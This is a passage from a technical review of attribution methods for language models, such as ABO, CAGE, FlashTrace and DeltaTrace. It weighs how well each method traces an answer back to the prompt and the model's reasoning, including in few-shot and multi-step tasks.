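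It follows that the loss has no minimum. Whatever the biases are, lowering them all improves the loss, and in the limit the penalty disappears, along with any preference for sparse scores. In practice the algorithm stops after 50 to 200 steps, so the result depends on the starting biases, the learning rate and the stopping rule. (The argument requires a bias on every position that the model can attend to. It fails if the context also includes earlier tokens of a longer answer that have no bias of their own.)

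Adding the same number to every bias can change the shares, and therefore the Hit Ratio. Biases can also be negative, and the paper gives no rule for turning negative biases into scores. Suppose a prompt has 10 relevant tokens with a bias of 1 and 90 distractor tokens with a bias of −1. Adding 2 to every bias gives 3 and 1, which affect the model in exactly the same way. The table shows the Hit Ratio under four possible rules.

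| Rule | Biases of 1 and −1 | Biases of 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set negative biases to zero | 100% | 25% |
| Use absolute values | 10% | 25% |
| Use σ(α) | 23% | 13% |
| Use e^α | 45% | 45% |

Only the last rule gives the same result for both, so using e^α would be an easy fix. Penalizing the squared biases would also work, because that penalty is lowest when their average is zero. Adding the same amount to every bias doesn't change their order, so this objection has little effect on the pruning results.

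Confident answers, which are probably common in the needle test, raise another difficulty. If the model already gives "Yin" a probability of 0.98, the first term of the loss is only 0.02, while a single token with a bias of zero adds 0.05 to the penalty even at the lowest λ. The early steps would then mostly lower the biases, and the needle would stand out only if its effect on the answer were strong enough to offset the penalty.

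Publishing results for different starting points, values of λ and numbers of steps would show how much these problems matter in practice. If the rankings and Hit Ratios barely changed, the problems would be mostly theoretical.

### Shared biases, variance and cost

Early versions of ABO had a separate bias for each token in every head and layer. On LLaMA-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, a 4,000-token prompt would then need about 4 million biases, instead of 4,000 when all heads share one bias per token. Zhang and colleagues report that separate biases made the optimization unstable and slower to converge without improving the attributions, while shared biases gave more precise scores with the same or less computation. They publish no figures for the comparison. However, a shared bias that strengthens a useful head also changes every other head, including those that act as sinks or track punctuation.

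The researchers acknowledge that optimizing each prompt separately makes the scores vary between runs and between examples, especially when the loss has many local minima. They don't report how much the scores vary. Some of the variation may come from the random starting biases, which they used to avoid favouring any token. Starting every bias at zero would also treat the tokens equally and would remove that source of noise.

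ABO needs one forward and one backward pass per step, for up to 200 steps per prompt. That is far less computation than AtMan's 10,000 runs for a 10,000-token prompt, but far more than gradient norm's single backward pass. The paper calls ABO inexpensive in its introduction, but mentions the compute needed to use it on a large scale in its limitations section.

All these results come from the group that designed the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the sources of replies through multi-turn conversations with AI agents. It compares averaged attention, AT2, AttnTrace, ContextCite and a text-similarity method, but not ABO.

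## When the answer depends on several parts of the prompt

Copying a password from a long prompt is among the easiest tasks for a language model, because all the evidence is in one sentence, which contains the exact words of the answer. Many real answers depend on more than one sentence. The answer to a question about a contract may depend on both a clause and a definition twenty pages earlier. A model that works from examples must infer a rule that isn't written in the prompt, and a model that reasons at length bases its answer partly on its own earlier text.

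A saliency method can do well when the answer depends on a single fact and still fail when it depends on several. Suppose a prompt mentions that Ines has the key and, much later, that Ines is in room 12, and the model answers that the key is in room 12. A saliency map that highlights only the later sentence includes the words of the answer but omits the fact that made them relevant. Leave-one-out should identify both sentences, but the needle test can't show whether other methods do, because its prompts contain only one fact.

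### One example that decides the rule

Few-shot prompts teach a model a task through worked examples, a process called in-context learning. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested whether saliency methods can find the one example that determines what the task is.

In one task, the examples "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit both adding two letters and doubling. The example "vvv → vvvvv" rules out doubling, so the model should continue "i →" with "iii". Four other tasks have the same structure, and a sixth only requires looking up a value. A saliency method succeeds if it gives the deciding example the highest score of all the examples (top-1) or one of the two highest (top-2). Top-2 is reasonable because the model has to compare the deciding example with at least one other. With ten examples, chance is 10%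 for top-1 and 20% for top-2.

Ye and colleagues wrote 360 questions per task, fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to solve them, and dropped the questions that a model got wrong. Input erasure, which blocks all attention to one example and measures how much the answer's probability falls, generally found the deciding example most often. It is similar to applying AtMan to whole examples. The tasks favour this method because they are designed so that the model needs the deciding example to answer correctly.

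Gradient norm was usually the best of the three gradient methods, especially on the top-2 measure, and it often beat attention weights. Integrated gradients was the worst of the three on all six tasks, even though it takes more computation. Ye and colleagues suspect the cause is the path from zero vectors to the real prompt. Halfway along that path, the embeddings no longer represent the same task, so the gradients there are for a different one.

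The comparison wasn't quite even, however. With erasure, gradient norm and gradient × input, the researchers explained the difference between the probability of the correct answer and that of the answer under the rejected rule. This cancels the influence of text that supports both answers equally. With integrated gradients, they explained the correct answer alone. The study therefore shows that a simple gradient can beat a method that needs more computation, but not how large the gap would be on equal terms.

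Larger models were harder to explain with gradients, much as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found with medical biographies. When asked which example had helped most, larger models answered more accurately, but accuracy fell consistently as the number of examples rose from 10 to 50 and 100. On Gemma-2-2B, the gradient methods stayed as accurate or improved over the same range, while the accuracy expected by chance on the top-2 measure fell from 20% to 2%. The fine-tuning had covered all three lengths, so the longer prompts were not new to the model.

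### When the deciding example isn't needed

Erasure found the deciding example less often than the design suggests. On Gemma-2-2B, its top-1 accuracy was 92.2% for adding or doubling, but between 50.0% and 56.0% on the other four rule tasks. This seems to be because models have default rules. In one task, the correct output is either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differs from the rest. Without the deciding example, the model used the position rule by default, answering 98% of the questions correctly when position was the right rule and 0.5% when difference was.

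Each rule was correct for half of the questions. If erasure always found the deciding example when the model needed it and picked at random otherwise, its accuracy would be 55% for top-1 and 60% for top-2. The measured values were 56.0% and 58.2% for this task, and only slightly lower for two others where the model had an equally firm default. Erasure may therefore have made few real mistakes in these tasks, and the answer key may have been wrong about half the time.

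This explanation doesn't account for all the results. In the adjective and title-case task, the default was weaker (68.5% against 31.5%), but erasure reached only 51.1%. In the add-or-double task, the default was similarly weak and erasure did very well, presumably because removing the example lowered the model's confidence under either rule.

Ye and colleagues describe three of the tasks as hard to interpret with any method. In those tasks, the model often didn't need the deciding example, so a method that ranked it low may have been faithful. Even when a task is designed to require the planted evidence, each question needs a test of whether removing that evidence changes the model's answer.

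### Reasoning that comes between prompt and answer

Ye and colleagues also let a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model write out its reasoning on the task about adding or doubling. They then explained only the final answer and compared the scores of the ten examples, ignoring the reasoning's own scores. The table gives the results in percent.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Share of score on the reasoning |
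|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 | 20 | – |
| Input erasure | 11.3 | 17.4 | 82.1 |
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| Gradient × input | 14.9 | 29.8 | 23.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 22.7 | 42.9 |

On the top-1 measure, every method is within five points of chance. The paper's conclusion that gradient norm is still the best method holds only on the top-2 measure.

Erasure's result may be correct. Once the model has written "add two letters", it can apply the rule without using the examples again. Blocking an example while leaving the reasoning in place measures only the example's direct effect on the answer. The user probably also wants to know the indirect effect, which comes from the example leading the model to write that rule.

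Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured the same problem in a retrieval task with several facts scattered through a long context. They applied AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, to correct answers from Qwen3-8B. When the model answered directly, about 80% of the score fell on text the model had generated, presumably earlier words of the answer. When it reasoned first, that share rose to over 90%, and the fraction of key prompt tokens among the 10% with the highest scores dropped from 26% to 9%.

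Dilution by the reasoning tokens could explain the first change, but it can't explain the second, because Pan and colleagues left generated tokens out of the ranking. At 9%, direct attribution had become no better than random selection at finding the evidence.

### Passing scores back along a chain

One remedy is to explain the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Suppose a prompt reads "The van carries 5 crates of 6 jars. Four jars break. The ferry leaves at noon. How many jars are left?" The model writes "The van carries 30 jars", then "After the breakage, 26 are left", then "The answer is 26". The first three rows of the table show invented direct scores for each of these sentences. The scores leave out the question, and each row adds up to 1.

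| Text to explain | Van | Breakage | Ferry | "30 jars" | "26 are left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 jars" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | – | – |
| "26 are left" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| "The answer is 26" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Answer, one step back | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Answer, two steps back | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The direct scores are zero for the van sentence and equal for the ferry and breakage sentences. Tracing back one step divides the 0.80 on "26 are left" among that sentence's sources in proportion to their scores. The breakage sentence gains 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, and "30 jars" gains 0.40. A second step divides this 0.40 between the van and ferry sentences. The two relevant sentences end up with 86% of the score.

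Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call their version of this procedure CAGE. It applies an existing saliency method to every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero and scales each row to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total scores are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and Aⁿ collects all paths of n steps. The sum is finite because text can influence only what comes after it.

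Because the rows are scaled, all of the answer's score eventually reaches the prompt, even if the model supplied one of the steps from memory. The method also passes back a sentence's score as a whole. If the model had written "The van, which must catch the ferry, carries 30 jars", the part of the prompt about the ferry would get credit even though the answer never used that clause.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the direct scores on the prompt, using five base methods and four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the deletion test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, highest-scoring first, and tracked the probability of the original output. They reported the result as RISE, where lower is better, and MAS, a variant that also reflects how well the size of the scores matches the fall in probability.

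CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on mathematical word problems, and 11% on MoreHopQA, whose questions combine facts, and on a task of listing claims from the prompt.

The gain depended heavily on the base method. On MoreHopQA with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, RISE fell from 0.305 to 0.230 with sentence removal, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 with a combination of attention and integrated gradients. This may be because the combination gave poorer direct scores, and errors in those scores multiply along a path.

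The paper's larger figure, an average gain of 40% in coverage, is much weaker evidence. Coverage is the fraction of relevant sentences in a word problem that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score, which is 1/k when k sentences are relevant. In the printed example, relevant and unrelated sentences alternate, so the prompt has at most 2k sentences. A method that scored every sentence alike would give each at least 1/(2k), the minimum needed to count as covered. If the other prompts have the same layout, this method would reach perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from unrelated ones, while the best result in the paper is 0.635.

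### FlashTrace and the number of steps

CAGE works with sentences because tracing each token separately takes far more computation. A 5,000-token response would need 5,000 separate explanations, which Pan and colleagues estimate can take over ten hours with integrated gradients. Their method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of text as one target.

When position i attends to token j, the contribution is the attention weight a(i, j) times a vector v_j that depends only on token j. For a span S, the contributions therefore add up to

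Σ_{i in S} a(i, j) v_j = v_j × Σ_{i in S} a(i, j)

The software can add up the attention weights first and multiply by the vector once, however long the span is. FlashTrace scores the combined contribution by how much smaller the span's combined vector would be without it. Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. But if other parts of the calculation push two tokens of the span in opposite directions, their vectors partly cancel in the sum, and the score no longer reflects what happened at each token.

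FlashTrace first scores the prompt and reasoning tokens by how much they contributed to the final answer. A second pass then explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first pass, and so on. FlashTrace adds up the prompt scores from all passes. According to Pan and colleagues, even one extra pass makes the result more faithful.

In *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues objected that FlashTrace follows too few steps. In the example with the jars, stopping one step back gives the van sentence a score of 0.08 instead of 0.44. The researchers studied models that answer questions about images. In one of their examples, a police officer's cap supports the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the reasoning. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranks it 51st, and adding up all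 paths ranks it 2nd. FlashTrace differs from following the strongest path, however, because it carries the scores of all the reasoning tokens back together.

Their own method, VTRACE, adds up the paths as

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

where W contains the direct scores and γ determines how much longer paths count. With γ = 1 and rows that add up to 1, this is the formula in CAGE. On the MMStar benchmark, deleting image patches in VTRACE's order gave a RISE score of 0.352, against 0.394 for FlashTrace. But VTRACE also subtracts the average contribution of each type of input before it scores the tokens, so the extra paths may not explain the whole gain.

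Results on text give the objection little support. Liang and colleagues compared FlashTrace, using one recursive step, with DeltaTrace on chains of variable assignments, in which one variable takes its value from another. If one step were too few, FlashTrace should have scored worse than DeltaTrace on long chains. On Qwen3.5-9B, its RISE score was 0.042 worse than DeltaTrace's for chains of two links, 0.015 worse for four and six links, and 0.002 better for ten. This evidence is indirect, since DeltaTrace could itself be less accurate on long chains, and the two-link prompts also contained two extra chains.

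### Explaining the whole response

DeltaTrace mostly removes the need to choose how many steps to follow, because it usually explains the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning. The van sentence then gets credit for "30 jars" directly. The first three rows of the table add up to 1.0 for the van, 0.5 for the breakage and 0.2 for the ferry. The drawback is that every part of the reasoning counts. If the model had first considered the ferry and dismissed it, the ferry sentence would score higher, even though the answer didn't depend on it.

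DeltaTrace works backwards through the network to divide the change caused by masking among the tokens. It uses the average slope between the original and masked runs, rather than the slope at a single point as an ordinary gradient does. For the saturated needle discussed under gradient-based methods, the average slope is 0.98, which is the true effect of removing it, while the ordinary gradient is 0.004. Where attention weights and value vectors both change, DeltaTrace divides their joint effect equally between them. It therefore includes the question's role in directing attention, which relevance propagation leaves out when it holds the weights constant.

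On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. It scored 0.232 on mathematics and 0.070 on MoreHopQA, compared with 0.349 and 0.128 for FlashTrace. The test suits DeltaTrace because both mask tokens in the same way, and the test rescores the same response whose log probability DeltaTrace divides among tokens. On 48 HotpotQA questions, the 30% of the text that DeltaTrace selected included every supporting fact for 85.4% of the questions, compared with 75.0% for FlashTrace and 87.5% for AttnLRP, a lead of one question for AttnLRP over DeltaTrace.

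Recall fell sharply when the model had to retrieve more items. The table gives the percentage of the planted text that each method recovered with 10% of the eligible tokens. The perturbation method masks one piece of the prompt at a time, and IFR is the single-pass method that FlashTrace builds on.

| Method | 2 keys | 4 keys | 8 keys | 2 values | 4 values | 8 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
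| Perturbation | 39.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 25.5 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| AttnLRP | 21.5 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 15.9 |
| IFR | 47.1 | 32.8 | 1.2 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 17.9 |
| FlashTrace | 46.3 | 39.6 | 7.7 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 19.5 |
| DeltaTrace | 67.2 | 47.2 | 13.6 | 77.8 | 56.8 | 25.2 |

With eight keys, four of these five methods do worse than random selection. Part of the decline could come from the size of the selection, since selecting 10% of the text can recover at most half of the planted sentences if they make up 20% of it. That limit can't push a method below chance, but the question may explain those scores because it has to name all eight keys. If the question's tokens are eligible, the names could take up much of the selection, and it would be reasonable for a method to score them highly.

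FlashTrace's extra passes help most with four or eight items. With two items, IFR does slightly better in a single pass, perhaps because the model can retrieve both without much intermediate text.

All these deletion tests keep the original response fixed. Masking the van sentence leaves "30 jars" in the response, so the model can still go on to "26". The tests measure how well the prompt supports a given text, not whether the model would have reached the same answer without the sentence. To find that out, researchers would have to delete the sentence, let the model reason from scratch several times, and count how often the answer changed.

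### Length and the ranking of methods

Ye and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest controlled result on prompt length, because the task stays the same as the number of examples rises. The gradient methods did not get worse with more examples, which agrees with the steady contrast of gradient norm on Mistral in the needle test. But the prompts were short. Each example in the lookup task has about eight tokens, so a hundred examples have fewer than 1,000 tokens, the shortest length in Zhang and colleagues' main results.

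The other experiments mostly vary something besides prompt length. Pan and colleagues compared direct answers with reasoned ones, which changes the output length, and found a real loss, but they tested only two conditions. They also traced reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens to measure computing time. Liang and colleagues varied the number of keys, values and links, and timed responses of different lengths, but they do not state how long their prompts were. Walker and Ewetz used short prompts. A typical MoreHopQA prompt in their paper has 146 words, and the prompts for listing claims contain nine claims.

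The ranking of methods from the needle test only partly holds when the answer depends on several parts of the prompt. Input erasure beat gradients on few-shot prompts, as AtMan beat them on needles. Gradient norm was near chance on needles when judged by its share of the score, but it was one of the better methods when Ye and colleagues ranked whole examples. When the model reasoned before answering, erasure fell behind gradient norm on the top-2 measure, and removing one piece at a time was among the weakest methods for retrieving several keys. HETA came first in Pramanik and colleagues' own test with two passages, but it did worst of eight methods on MMStar when Yuan and colleagues ranked only image patches.

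None of these comparisons include AT2 or Attention Bias Optimization, the two strongest methods in the Mistral needle tests. AT2 could do poorly on reasoning, because it learns its weights for the attention heads by removing parts of the text while the response stays fixed. If its training doesn't also remove parts of the reasoning, it is unlikely to learn to favour the heads that link the answer to earlier steps. One could test this by using AT2 as the base method in CAGE, with separate weights for the prompt and the reasoning.
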